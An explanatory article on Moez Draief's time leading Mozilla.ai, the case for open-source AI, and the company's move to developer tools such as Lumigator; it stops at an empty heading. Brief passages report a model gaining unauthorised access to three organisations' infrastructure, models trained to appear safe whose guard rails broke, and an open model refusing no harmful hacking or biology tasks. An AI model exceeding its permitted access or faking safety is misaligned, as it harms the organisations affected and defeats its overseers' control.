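# Moez Draief at Mozilla.ai: the case for trustworthy open-source AI and the move to developer tools

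## What was Mozilla.ai set up to do, and why was Moez Draief chosen to lead it?

Moez Draief is a computer scientist who was the first managing director of Mozilla.ai, a company the Mozilla Foundation launched in March 2023 with $30 million to build a trustworthy, independent, open-source AI ecosystem. He no longer runs it. AI Engineer's directory entry *Mozilla.ai* lists John Dickerson as chief executive, and the profile page *Moez Draief*, from the consultancy Bain, lists Draief as a partner in London.

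A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4, released the same month Mozilla.ai launched, is a closed LLM, meaning that people can use it only through its owner's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds), though the developer may keep the training data and code private. Open-source AI is AI that anyone may use, study, modify and share. People have long disputed how much of a model a developer must release to earn that label, and Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, still treated the question as unsettled in August 2026, in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*.

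### The Mozilla organisations

The name "Mozilla" covers several organizations, and the differences between them matter for judging how independent Mozilla.ai was. The parent is the Mozilla Foundation, a California nonprofit founded in July 2003. According to its *Independent Auditors’ Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2023, it wholly owns a group of for-profit companies. The Mozilla Corporation makes the Firefox browser, MZLA Technologies maintains the Thunderbird email program, and Mozilla Ventures invests in start-ups. Mozilla.ai appears in the accounts as "MZL.AI".

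Most of the group's money comes from search companies, which pay for a place in Firefox. In 2023, royalties, largely from these deals, made up $495 million of the group's $653 million in revenue. In *Financing an Open Internet*, the finance and operating chiefs, Muhlheim and Plohman, explain that the group's companies pass some of their income up to the Foundation ($18.6 million in 2023), which also raises donations and grants ($7.8 million that year). Their diagram shows search and other revenue also going to Mozilla.ai, so a company meant as a counterweight to big technology firms would rely indirectly on payments from search companies.

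Alsop (2023), in *Mozilla invests $30M to launch Mozilla.ai*, reported that the Foundation would fund the new company, which would be a separate entity from both the Foundation and the Corporation. Mozilla.ai had its own management and board, but the Foundation owned all of it. This arrangement presumably gave it more freedom, since it did not have to fit into Firefox's product plans or run as a charitable programme. A later Mozilla Foundation post on the appointment of Nabiha Syed, its executive director, places Draief in Mozilla's senior leadership beside the heads of the Corporation and Ventures.

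Mozilla started Ventures in November 2022 with $35 million, and by the time Muhlheim and Plohman wrote, it had put $12.7 million into 45 companies, at about $275,000 per investment. By contrast, the Foundation put nearly as much as the whole Ventures fund into Mozilla.ai, a single company that would write software itself.

### What Mozilla meant by trustworthy AI

Mozilla took the phrase "trustworthy AI" from a European expert group and redefined it in a paper, "Creating Trustworthy AI". Mozilla published a draft in May 2020 after 18 months of conversations, research and experiments, revised it in response to public comments, and finalized it on 15 December 2020. Surman described the paper as more like an action plan than traditional research.

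In the paper the Mozilla Foundation defined trustworthy AI as AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust", technology that considers accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. Its idea of AI was broad as well, taking in plain algorithms and automation along with the people who maintain the systems. Nobody could audit a product against that definition as it stands. The more usable part is a pair of principles from another chapter, the Mozilla Foundation's *Introduction to the Theory of Change*:

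- **Agency:** designers build AI with the personal agency of its users in mind, and treat privacy, transparency and well-being as key considerations.
- **Accountability:** companies answer for it when their AI systems discriminate, abuse data or make people unsafe.

Surman later gave everyday examples of agency and accountability in an interview with Matsakis (2023), *Mozilla's Mark Surman on what worries him about AI*. Agency is being able to tell YouTube's recommendation engine that you want to see less of something. Accountability means that when an AI system makes a biased decision about a loan or a job interview, the people who deployed it have to answer for the harm. A software company can do far more about agency than about accountability. It can build controls that give users a say, but making people answer for harm takes regulators and courts, and software can at most supply them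 with evidence.

The Mozilla Foundation's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020) covered consumer technology: social media, search, shopping, smart devices, and lending and hiring platforms. Mozilla acknowledged the harms of government surveillance, police facial recognition and autonomous weapons but left most of the work on them to other organisations. It also listed eight challenges, from bias and privacy to the climate. The first in the accompanying overview is monopoly: only a handful of technology giants have the resources to build AI, which stifles competition. Mozilla pressed this complaint hardest when it launched Mozilla.ai.

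Mozilla based its idea of success on its own history. Regulators had reined in Microsoft's use of Windows to push Internet Explorer, open-source developers had created Firefox, web developers had adopted common standards, and consumers had moved to the new browsers. Mozilla wanted similar changes in AI, with people building AI increasingly using trustworthy guidelines and technologies, early adopters taking up trustworthy products, consumers choosing or demanding them, and governments using new and existing laws to improve the field. It planned to pursue this mainly through research, advocacy and grants, and was directing its annual movement-building spending of $20 million or more to trustworthy AI. But developers who wanted to build trustworthy AI needed tools, which campaigns and grants would produce only indirectly.

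### The launch

Mozilla (2023) announced Mozilla.ai on 22 March 2023, in a blog post by Surman that described it as "a startup — and a community". Its purpose was to make it easy to develop trustworthy AI products, and Mozilla was putting in an initial $30 million. Surman wrote that thousands of founders, engineers, scientists and activists were already taking a different approach to AI, but that the most significant work and investment was still "happening the same old way" at the big technology and cloud companies. Mozilla.ai was meant to give those taking the different approach a place to work together outside big tech and academia.

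The 2020 paper was mainly about protecting people who use consumer products, whereas the company would serve the people who make them. This shift relied on a reasonable but then untested assumption that developers who find trustworthy components easy to use would pass the benefit on to the public.

Mozilla named two initial aims. One was to build tools that make generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) safer and more transparent. The same day, Surman and Draief (2023) called this a "trust layer" on top of LLMs in *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*. The other aim was to build people-centered recommendation systems (software that picks which videos, posts or products a person sees) that "don't misinform or undermine our well-being".

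These aims have different origins. Mozilla had already campaigned over YouTube's recommendations by the end of 2020. Generative AI was in the news at the time, and the post opens with GPT-4 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Pursuing both in one small company was ambitious, and Surman named no product, date or measure of success for either, saying only that more would follow "in the coming months". The company later narrowed its scope and settled on developer tools, software that helps programmers choose, connect, test and run AI models.

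The first board consisted of Surman, Karim Lakhani of Harvard, and Navrina Singh of the AI-governance company Credo. Mozilla's announcement lists Draief only as managing director, though some trade reports also put him on the board.

About a week later, Surman explained the commercial reasoning in ITPro's *Inside Mozilla’s mission to champion 'trustworthy' AI development*. He said OpenAI was candid about the risks of generative AI while rushing products out with Microsoft. He doubted that the people creating the risks were doing enough, or could do enough, to help others mitigate them, and he saw "a real gap in the market" for an independent party. His argument has some merit, because a company that grades its own model has a conflict of interest. But if the model is closed, an outside toolmaker can only test and filter its output, not inspect its parameters or training data, so the case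 for a trust layer depends partly on the case for open models.

### What $30 million could pay for

The launch post did not promise a model to rival GPT-4, because Mozilla.ai had far less money than OpenAI. Storyboard18, citing the investment database PitchBook, put OpenAI's total fundraising at more than $60 billion as of January 2026, or two thousand times the money behind Mozilla.ai. That total includes nearly three years of fundraising after the launch, so it overstates the gap in March 2023. But even if OpenAI had raised only a sixtieth of the total by then, it would have had $1 billion, more than thirty times as much as Mozilla.ai.

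Mozilla could not have closed the gap through greater effort, either. The whole group spent $497 million in 2023, including $261 million on software development, and ended the year with about $1.27 billion in cash and investments. Mozilla.ai's $30 million was about 6 per cent of that year's spending, and it had to cover everything because the company had no revenue yet. At an assumed cost of $300,000 per engineer per year, it would pay for about 33 engineers for three years, with nothing left for computing. That is a sensible budget for writing tools, and perhaps for adapting models that other people have already trained, but it is far too little to train a frontier model and keep replacing it as competitors release better ones.

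Mozilla later made this point less clear by describing the company, in a timeline of its AI work, as a research and development lab "developing trustworthy and open-source AI models" (Mozilla, 2024). That description could be accurate, since small or adapted models would fit the budget, but the launch announcement, which mentions tools and recommendation systems, is the better guide to the original plan.

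### Draief's route to the job

Surman explained the choice of Draief in one sentence of the launch post, saying that Draief had spent more than a decade working on practical applications of cutting-edge AI, as an academic at Imperial College and the London School of Economics (LSE) and as a chief scientist in industry. Other records mostly support this description, although it makes the LSE post sound larger than it was.

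Draief has an engineering degree from the École Polytechnique and a doctorate from Université Paris Cité. His LSE profile lists a Marie Curie research fellowship at Cambridge, an associate professorship at Imperial, and a move to industry in 2016. He has said he spent ten years at Imperial, which would put his arrival in about 2006. He became chief scientist for artificial intelligence at Noah's Ark Lab, the research arm of the Chinese technology company Huawei. By September 2020 he was global chief scientist and vice president of data science and engineering at the consultancy Capgemini. On 7 September 2020 he also began a three-year appointment as visiting professor in practice in LSE's Department of Statistics, which would still have been running when Mozilla.ai launched.

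Draief's research had little to do with chatbots. *KONG* (Draief, Kutzkov and colleagues, 2018), a paper from his Huawei years, presents a method for comparing graphs, which are networks of points and links, when the order in which the links appeared carries information. Examples include a person's path through a website and a program's sequence of calls to other software, which can reveal malware. The method turns the surroundings of each point into a string of labels, counts the short sequences in that string, and keeps a compressed summary of the counts, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of links. The paper also mentions ratings in recommendation systems as a possible use, which is loosely related to Mozilla.ai's second aim. It is evidence of skill in making algorithms run at scale, but has no bearing on language models.

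Draief's consulting work looks closer to what Mozilla wanted. While he was a vice president at Capgemini Invent, he said in an interview for DataIQ's *The most influential people in data and AI* that his job was to translate business problems into "the language of data and algorithms" and back again. His clients were in government, finance, life sciences and telecommunications. He expected breakthroughs in advanced analytics over the next decade to bring many risks to privacy, jobs and society, and he wanted to help companies, governments and regulators foster innovation while anticipating those risks. His language was milder than Mozilla's about monopoly, and he did not mention open source, but his views were compatible with a company that was supposed to make safer tools for other organisations.

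The most likely reason Mozilla chose Draief is that he could read the research and had also spent years getting large organisations to use it. Bain now credits him with having "founded and led" Mozilla.ai, but "founded" overstates his role. Mozilla conceived and funded the company, and he was still its "incoming" managing director on launch day. He had previously worked at universities, a very large technology company and a consultancy, whereas this job was to build a start-up from nothing.

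## What case did Draief make for open-source AI?

Draief made his public case for open-source AI mainly in 2023, in an article he wrote with Surman, a statement he signed and evidence he gave to a House of Lords committee. Only the evidence is entirely in his own words. The article is mostly about economic power and the statement mostly about safety, and open-source AI could do well on one but badly on the other.

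### Computing power and lock-in

The article came out in Fortune on 22 March 2023, the day Mozilla.ai launched. Surman and Draief began by arguing that established technology companies had supplied the computing power, and much of the money, behind most of the new AI models. These companies were now launching cloud services (computing that customers rent over the internet) that start-ups and other companies would have to build on. If they gained control of that market, Surman and Draief warned, change would be "nearly impossible".

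Surman and Draief then compared AI with the last era of technology and feared it would bring more monopolies, "misinformation rabbit holes" and regional imbalances of economic power. This step is weaker because concentrated ownership explains monopoly and regional imbalance fairly directly, but misinformation less well. A recommendation engine that maximises engagement can do the same damage when a small company runs it. They mentioned engineers who had left big platforms to build engines that give users more control. That means changing the software's goal, though, and publishing the code wouldn't do that.

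Surman and Draief's remedy was an open-source toolkit that developers, artists and companies could use to add AI that is "trustworthy by default" to whatever they were building. Defaults matter because developers often use ready-made components without changing the settings, so the people who write the components decide a good deal about the finished product. As an example, Surman and Draief said they had begun working with researchers on algorithms to help people notice when AI is deceitful or hallucinating (stating falsehoods as fact). A developer could build such a tool into an app alongside ChatGPT.

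They also said that success might mean everyone owning a personal AI that dealt with social networks, online shops and the government on their behalf, did mundane tasks and summarised whatever needed a decision. "Trusted third parties" would run it, not the companies or governments it negotiated with. This makes sense, since a shop has little reason to supply an assistant that bargains hard against it. But Surman and Draief didn't say who the third parties would be, how they would make money or who would check them. Open code would help with the checking only if the operator could show that it was running that code.

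For infrastructure, they imagined a cheap, low-carbon cloud platform that a network of small companies or a cooperative of app developers might own. They also wanted Western governments to set up public research clouds, so that researchers, start-ups and nonprofits could attempt projects comparable to those on the dominant companies' clouds. They saw the dominant companies as part of the solution, "but only a small part".

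The research clouds matter more to the argument than the single paragraph about them suggests. If the problem starts with who owns the computing power, a free toolkit doesn't address the cause, and Mozilla could not afford to build a rival cloud.

Draief gave a more practical version of the economic case on 8 November 2023, in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He said large companies use open source to share innovations with each other, and companies with less expertise build on the software as it matures. As more people take an interest, they make it easier to deploy and maintain, which he called a "virtuous circle". His example was scikit-learn, a machine-learning library developed by American and French academics and used by many British businesses and government agencies. He thought Britain had a lot to gain from open source because it has no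 big technology companies of its own. Scikit-learn is good evidence for open software in general but weaker evidence for open LLMs, because contributors can improve a library piece by piece, whereas training a large model takes a lot of money at once.

### Openness as a safety measure

Draief also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. He is 24th on a list of 1,821 signatories, with no affiliation beside his name. *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, by Surman, Bdeir and colleagues, dates the statement to 31 October 2023.

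The signatories concede that malicious people can abuse openly available models and ill-equipped developers can deploy them. They reply that proprietary technology carries the same risks, and that public access and scrutiny make technology "safer, not more dangerous". They call it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control can prevent society-wide harm. They also warn that rushing into the wrong regulation can concentrate power.

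The statement has three aims:

- to speed up understanding of AI's capabilities, risks and harms through independent research and shared knowledge;
- to increase public scrutiny and accountability by helping regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems;
- to lower the barriers for new companies that want to create responsible AI.

A person could reject the idea that proprietary control is the *only* path to safety and still want some models to stay closed. The claim that scrutiny makes technology safer goes further. The signatories include Yann LeCun of Meta, three people from the French AI company Mistral, and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. They say they hold different views about how developers should manage and release open-source AI, so Draief's signature commits him to the view that openness is critical to safety, but not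 to releasing the weights (trained parameters) of every model.

Eight days later he told the Communications and Digital Committee that regulators should think in terms of a "gradient of openness" rather than a choice between open and closed. Its dimensions were the training data, the training process, the model and its weights, and the evaluation methods. Developers might open any of these, depending on a model's capabilities and how much confidence people had in it. Baroness Fraser pressed him for a minimum standard, but he declined to give one. He said developers could even open data and code "without making them available", by describing them in detail or letting outsiders examine them through an interface. He thought "more open is better", within limits.

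This is more careful than the Joint Statement's closing line, which calls openness "an antidote, not a poison". It is also hard to hold anyone to, because a company could publish a long description of its data, keep everything else private and still claim to be on the gradient.

Draief argued that open technology is safer because many people can examine it, test it in different settings and supply fixes, while a few engineers in one part of the world would miss things. "Security through secrecy and obscurity is not the way forward", he said. He also complained that some companies trained models to appear safe, but the guard rails broke soon after deployment. So he wanted users, developers and regulators to keep testing models, and Britain to train people who could do it, since building and testing models take the same skills.

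But Draief also warned that if testing became too onerous, only a few companies could afford to pass. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, was more optimistic. He expected independent tests with published results to make companies compete on safety, as crash ratings do for cars. Much of this disagreement depends on who pays for the tests, since public funding would remove most of the cost that worried Draief.

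The House of Lords committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), cited the "virtuous circle" and took a position close to Draief's. It recommended that the government make competition an explicit aim, avoid favouring open models at the expense of closed ones, and avoid stifling "low-risk" providers of open models, though Draief had never said which models were low-risk.

### Mozilla.ai's place in the wider plan

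Mozilla published *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* on 22 February 2024 as an update to its 2020 paper. The update lists Draief as one of 18 collaborators, separate from its five authors, so he had some part in it, but the wording is not necessarily his.

Surman and colleagues sort Mozilla's work into norms, consumer work, policy and products. Norms include fellowships and $2.7 million in grants for teaching responsible computing. Consumer work includes privacy campaigns and Fakespot, which detects fake product reviews, and policy work includes lobbying over the European Union's AI Act. Products include Mozilla.ai, llamafile (which packages an LLM as a single file that can run on a laptop) and Common Voice (a collection of voice data in more than 100 languages). Mozilla.ai's early work was on small, specialised language models that experts in a subject could adapt to their needs,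 a much more modest project than a personal AI for everyone.

Surman and colleagues mention the company again under policy, because of Draief's evidence to the Lords. They write that the evidence covered the market failures that keep smaller companies from getting GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. Draief does not mention GPUs in the corrected transcript, so they may have had another submission in mind.

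The paper is franker than the Joint Statement about the limits of openness. By 2024 Mozilla saw open source as a key ingredient of agency and accountability, but the paper warns that openness alone will not make models trustworthy or reduce their risks. Its example is Mistral 7B, an open model from September 2023. Researchers found that it had no content filters and would give users instructions for making bombs or harming themselves. Mistral's founder replied that safety was the responsibility of developers who build applications, not of companies that build models.

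If model makers take that view, someone has to give application developers the means to do the job. That may be the best argument for Mozilla.ai's trust layer, but the layer only helps if developers want to be careful.

### Models that nobody can recall

Someone who downloads a model to do harm will leave out the trust layer. They can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model, and the developer cannot take back downloaded copies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

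In 2023, the chair of the Communications and Digital Committee asked witnesses how anyone could test a model before deployment if private actors were going to modify it afterwards. She noted that an old model does not disappear when its maker releases a new one. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, answered that her company could take some weights down. That would stop new downloads from Hugging Face but would not remove existing copies. Draief did not take up the question and is not known to have answered it elsewhere.

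The worry was easier to set aside in 2023, when open models were well behind the best closed ones, but they have since come much closer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months in general capability since January 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An estimate dated 16 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag at six to seven months, but the two groups used different methods, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

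Safeguards for open-weight models have not kept pace with their capabilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them.

Draief's side can reasonably reply that a lag of several months gives the people who maintain software time to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models before equally capable open models arrive. Closed models are not reliably safe either. In *Open it up*, Artifacts notes Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to the production infrastructure of three organisations.

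But a head start of several months does little to protect against a weakness that becomes public on the day somebody fixes it, as Mozilla's own browser shows. Firefox's developers work in the open, so their security fixes can become public before users receive the update. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the model GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The openness that lets volunteers inspect the code had also shown an attacker where to look. To protect users, Mozilla would have to deliver updates faster. In biology a head start probably helps even less, because vaccines and treatments take far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

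The gradient is the most useful thing Draief said on this. It would let a developer publish its evaluations and describe its data while withholding the weights of a dangerous model. But he named no threshold for withholding weights and did not say who should set one. Viscount Camrose, then the UK's AI minister, took a similar position. According to the House of Lords report, he would have been "very much in favour" of open models if they stayed as they were, but he feared how the next generation would help malicious actors. Accepting a threshold means accepting part of the closed labs' case, at least for the most capable models.

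### Reading code and reading weights

The idea that a technology is safer when many people examine it comes from ordinary software. A programmer can read the source code, find the faulty line and send in a correction that everyone then receives, but nobody can do this with a list of weights. McDermid told the Communications and Digital Committee that he would learn nothing from looking at "2 million or 2 billion neuron weightings". He wanted more useful information, such as whether the training data matched the setting where people would use the model.

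Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it, either. Adriano Koshiyama of Holistic AI, a company that audits AI systems, told the same hearing that academics had documented race, gender and age biases in open-source facial recognition models for years, yet nobody had fixed the models and people were still using them. One of his clients had argued that a closed product was better in this respect, since the seller could bring in an outside tester and accept liability if something went wrong.

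Koshiyama nevertheless found open models much easier to audit, because he had everything he needed and didn't have to negotiate with a company's IT department, though he did have to know what the client would use the model for. Auditors can learn a lot by testing a model's behaviour, even if they don't understand its weights, and LLMs need a great deal of this testing. Mozilla's *The cost of cutting-edge* explains that researchers can check a model that looks for lung cancer in X-rays against doctors' diagnoses, but an LLM can do an almost endless number of tasks, so there is no single set of right answers to check it against.

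Outsiders can also test the behaviour of closed models through their owners' services. Open weights give them a fixed copy that the provider cannot change or withdraw during a study, and let them test how easily the safeguards can be removed. Open data also lets them audit the datasets themselves. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist and Mozilla adviser, found that hateful content increases as datasets grow, which would be very hard to establish without access to the data. She called for more audits of this kind in *With AIs Wide Open* (2023), an episode of Mozilla's podcast IRL. In the same episode, David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, worried that open LLMs would help people spread disinformation.

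Draief's argument is strongest for opening up data and evaluation methods, which the makers of open-weight models may keep private. It is also stronger on how openness helps people find faults than on how it helps them fix those faults.

### Whose computers?

Open models still need computers, and large technology companies own many of them. Surman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a GPU could cost as much as $30,000 and that training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of them. At that price, a thousand GPUs would have used up Mozilla.ai's entire $30 million.

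Mozilla's own work shows some signs of dependence, although the evidence is thin. *Let’s build an app for evaluating LLMs* describes a plan by Mozilla.ai's engineers for a model-testing tool that could use OpenAI's and Mistral's services as well as downloaded models. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, has discussed with Turing Post why even organisations that put open source first use closed tools while experimenting.

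However, renting computers creates less dependence than renting a model. A company that has downloaded a model can move it to another cloud or run it on its own machines, where no data flows back to the provider. Customers of a closed model have to accept whatever changes its owner makes. Open weights therefore protect well against lock-in by the model's maker, which was part of what Surman and Draief feared.

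GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are a poor solution to the cost of training the next model. Both come from Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek, whereas the hope in the Fortune article was for an alternative to the dominant American *and* Chinese platforms. A start-up that builds on these models can keep the versions it has downloaded, but it has no right to later ones. Draief saw this risk, telling the Lords that big companies that used to publish their research and tools had recently become more closed. Of the proposals in the Fortune article, the public research clouds and the cooperative platform come closest to addressing it. Surman was still looking for a counterweight in June 2026, when he called for an open-source "rebel alliance" against big technology companies (Surman 2026, *Mozilla President*).

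### Loss of control

Draief has made no known public statement on loss of control, the possibility that people could not correct or stop an advanced AI system that was acting against their interests. Nobody asked him about it at the Lords hearing. The Joint Statement mentions "society-scale harm" without distinguishing between people misusing AI and AI escaping human control. Surman and colleagues complain that makers of proprietary models use hypothetical catastrophes to draw lawmakers' attention away from bias and discrimination, but they also believe that openness will help mitigate catastrophic risks. Draief contributed to their paper, but that alone is not enough to attribute either view to him.

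His general argument could support either side. Outside researchers who have a model's weights may find dangerous behaviour that its developer missed or kept quiet about, which fits his objection to leaving safety to a few engineers. But he also expected people to find and fix many problems after deployment, which works only if somebody can still change the system or switch it off. The original developer can't change or switch off copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

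## How did the plan narrow to tools for developers?

Mozilla.ai launched in March 2023 to build recommendation systems that put people first and the "trust layer" that Surman and Draief described in Fortune (2023). By October 2024 it was building a tool to help programmers choose a model for summarising text. The company narrowed its plan in steps, most of them while Draief was managing director, but he is not known to have explained the change publicly.

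### A quiet first year

Mozilla.ai published very little in 2023. The *Technical Content* archive page on its blog lists nothing between the launch announcement and an account of a competition the company helped run that November. Mozilla's December review of the year, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), explains what the shopping tool Fakespot does, but for Mozilla.ai it gives only the $30 million and the aim of building a trustworthy AI ecosystem.

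In SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla.ai charts a new course with a turn toward profitability* (2025), John Dickerson, who became chief executive in March 2025, said the company had started as "more of a pure R&D lab". The Mozilla Foundation (2024) had called it "a commercial AI R+D lab" in May 2024. This partly explains the silence, since a lab can run experiments for months without having anything to release. But Surman had announced a community as well as a start-up, and its members couldn't contribute much to work they hadn't seen.

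In the November competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, entrants had 24 hours and one graphics card to fine-tune an open model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data chosen for a particular task. It suited Mozilla.ai's budget because it often changes only some of the model's parameters, so it costs far less than the original training, which can take more than a month.

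Mozilla.ai co-sponsored the competition. In *LLM evaluation at scale with the NeurIPS Large Language Model Efficiency Challenge*, the company's engineers explain that they checked whether each team had started from an approved open model and whether it had trained on the test questions or on text written by another LLM. They then repeated the fine-tuning for some entries and tested the resulting models with HELM, Stanford University's software for evaluating LLMs.

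This was harder than it sounds. One team's software package came to 100 gigabytes because it contained several versions of the training data. One evaluation stopped halfway through because HELM was fetching its summarisation data from a server that was down. The engineers concluded that people needed tools for comparing models from different sources, including models they had fine-tuned themselves, downloaded from Hugging Face or used through a provider's service. Lumigator, which the company announced in October 2024, closely fits this description.

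### Tools for other people's models

The engineers also built lm-buddy, an in-house framework for fine-tuning and evaluating models. In early 2024 they started on a product based on it, a platform for developing, deploying and testing LLMs with open-source software, as they explain in *Open Source in the Age of LLMs*.

Mozilla set out the plan on its blog in the first half of 2024. Mozilla.ai would help people find a suitable open model, fine-tune it on their own data and evaluate the result. Mozilla hoped that organisations would then have small, specialised models of their own and depend less on closed models "over which they have no ownership or control".

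Besides the cost of computing, Mozilla named three obstacles for small organisations. Model makers often kept their data and settings private, the field moved too quickly for outsiders to reproduce their work, and researchers had not agreed on a benchmark for comparing LLMs. Better evaluation tools would help with the lack of a benchmark, but model makers could still keep their training data private. Mozilla.ai was now mostly helping people use models that other organisations had released on their own terms.

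In their February 2024 paper, Surman and colleagues wrote that there were hundreds of open models besides Meta's, including EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, Hugging Face's BLOOM and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-180B. They thought open models wouldn't reach the mainstream until they were easier to use, more effective and more trustworthy. Of these three problems, developer tools can help most with ease of use.

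Mozilla.ai's engineers soon found that they couldn't avoid the format that OpenAI's service uses for requests and replies. Most LLM software, they wrote, had to work with either that format or Hugging Face's libraries, and any successful tool needed to support both. Developers can use OpenAI's format without paying OpenAI, as the engineers did when they sent requests to open models on their own server. But once a tool supports the format, a developer can connect it to OpenAI's closed models with very little extra work.

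### The missing recommendation systems

The second launch aim, work on recommendation systems, dropped out of the plan. Surman and colleagues did not mention it when they described Mozilla.ai's work in February 2024, and neither did the engineers when they described their main focus that year. The company is not known to have explained the change publicly. One likely reason is that anyone can download an open LLM and start working on it, but a better recommendation engine for YouTube is of little use unless YouTube agrees to run it.

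The closest thing to a people-centred recommender, *Build Your Own Timeline Algorithm* (2025), came later, from a personal project. Its creator presented the project at the open-source conference FOSDEM in 2025, and by 14 March Mozilla.ai had added it to its Blueprints, a collection of starter code for AI applications.

The program works with Mastodon, a social network that lets outside software download posts. A small language model on the user's computer turns each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program compares these embeddings with those of a reference set, such as posts the user has shared, and moves the most similar posts to the top of the timeline. The posts never leave the computer, and the user can choose a different reference set or rewrite the ranking formula.

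This gives people the agency that Mozilla asked for in 2020, since they decide what the algorithm is for. Ranking posts by their similarity to old favourites could still narrow what someone sees, but they would have chosen that ranking themselves. But *Build Your Own Timeline Algorithm* describes the project as a playground for learning about timeline algorithms and "not an end-user application", so it was another tool for developers.

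### Thirty-five interviews

In 2024 Mozilla.ai also spoke to potential users at 35 organisations, including start-ups, large enterprises, financial firms and government bodies. They ranged from machine-learning engineers to chief technology officers. Mozilla.ai usually asked what the organisation was using LLMs for, which methods it used, what difficulties it had met and what features it wanted. The company published the results that June as *Uncovering GenAI Trends* and said they would help shape its products.

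The interviewers' notes came to 18,481 words, or about 530 per organisation. An employee gave all the notes to three open models in turn and asked each to list ten takeaways about developing LLM solutions without including any names. The models were Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and a version of Meta's Llama 3 that the company Gradient had modified to read longer texts. The original Llama 3 could take in only about a third of the notes at once. All three models ran on a laptop, so the confidential notes never left the company.

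The employee drew three findings from the lists:

- **Evaluation:** many organisations found it difficult and slow to evaluate LLMs.
- **Privacy:** worries about data privacy and security influenced which tools they chose.
- **Reuse and customisation:** they wanted components they could reuse and models they could adapt to specific tasks.

Evaluation appears in all three models' lists, so the interviews give some support for building a tool to test models. The evidence on fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Phi-3's list includes organisations that avoided it because it seemed complex, slow and expensive. Easier tools might have persuaded them to try it, or they might have been content to do without it.

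None of the thirty takeaways mentions bias or harm to the public. The organisations' interest in accuracy overlaps with the original trust layer, but they mostly wanted LLM software that was cheaper, faster and easier to build. One would expect this from businesses, but it is a problem for a company that hoped to protect the public by serving developers.

The method has serious limits, however. The company used language models to avoid "confirmation bias and subjective interpretation", but its interviewers had already decided what to write down, and a model can't recover what they left out. The models gave no counts, so readers can't tell how many organisations complained about evaluation. The company also did not explain how it chose the 35 organisations, and those willing to talk to Mozilla may well like open source more than most.

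The lists also conflict on whether start-ups want to switch to open-source options, one of the most important questions for a company that wants people to adopt open models. According to Llama 3's list, start-ups prefer to stay with a single provider such as OpenAI because switching takes time, while according to Phi-3's, they prefer to switch to open-source options because these are easy to use. Only someone with the notes could tell which list is right.

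*Uncovering GenAI trends*, Mozilla's shorter version of the study, says the analysis "confirmed the trends we had anticipated". The same people had anticipated the trends and taken the notes, so this is weak evidence. The 35 conversations are better evidence than the summaries, and were a reasonable amount of research for a small company. But Mozilla.ai had been working on evaluation since the previous November, so the interviews probably confirmed its direction more than they changed it.

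### Lumigator

Mozilla announced Lumigator on 3 October 2024 in *Introducing Lumigator* (2024). Developers had hundreds of LLMs to choose from, and twice as many new ones had come out in 2023 as in 2022. Without a standard way to compare them, many teams picked a model because of hype or settled for one that didn't suit the job.

Mozilla.ai's own, longer post, *Introducing Lumigator*, explains how the tool would help. It began with summarisation, because organisations in many industries need it:

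1. The developer supplies a set of documents.
2. Each document needs a reference summary to serve as the right answer. The developer can provide these or have Lumigator generate them.
3. The developer picks several models, and Lumigator runs each one on the same documents.
4. Lumigator compares each model's summaries with the references and reports scores called ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore.

Developers can test models on their own data, which is an advantage over a public leaderboard. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' letters learns more from a test on its own letters than from a model's average score on school exam questions.

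Generating the reference summaries with a language model is convenient but risky, because a high score then means only that another model produces similar text, and the two may make the same mistakes. A careful developer would have a person write or at least check the references, but this is slow, and the organisations interviewed had already complained about how long evaluation takes.

The company planned invitation-only previews of Lumigator from November 2024 and a general release in January 2025. heise online's *The right language model for your own application* reported that the code was already public in October. Shortly before a live demonstration on 5 February 2025, the company announced in *Lumigator is here!* that developers could try the tool. It called this the "first Alpha Release", so Lumigator was less finished than planned. The tool still handled only summarisation, with translation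 to follow.

Draief may not have been in charge by then. Mozilla still named him as managing director when it wrote about Nabiha Syed's appointment in May 2024. Jane Silber was interim chief executive when she described Lumigator in *Empowering developers with open AI tools for a trustworthy future*, written for Mozilla's annual report, and she wrote about 2025 as though it was still to come. The date of the handover is unknown, so it isn't clear who was running the company on 3 October, but Silber was probably in charge by the alpha release. Most of the work that led to Lumigator happened under Draief, but she may have contributed as much to the finished tool as he did.

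### What the scores measure

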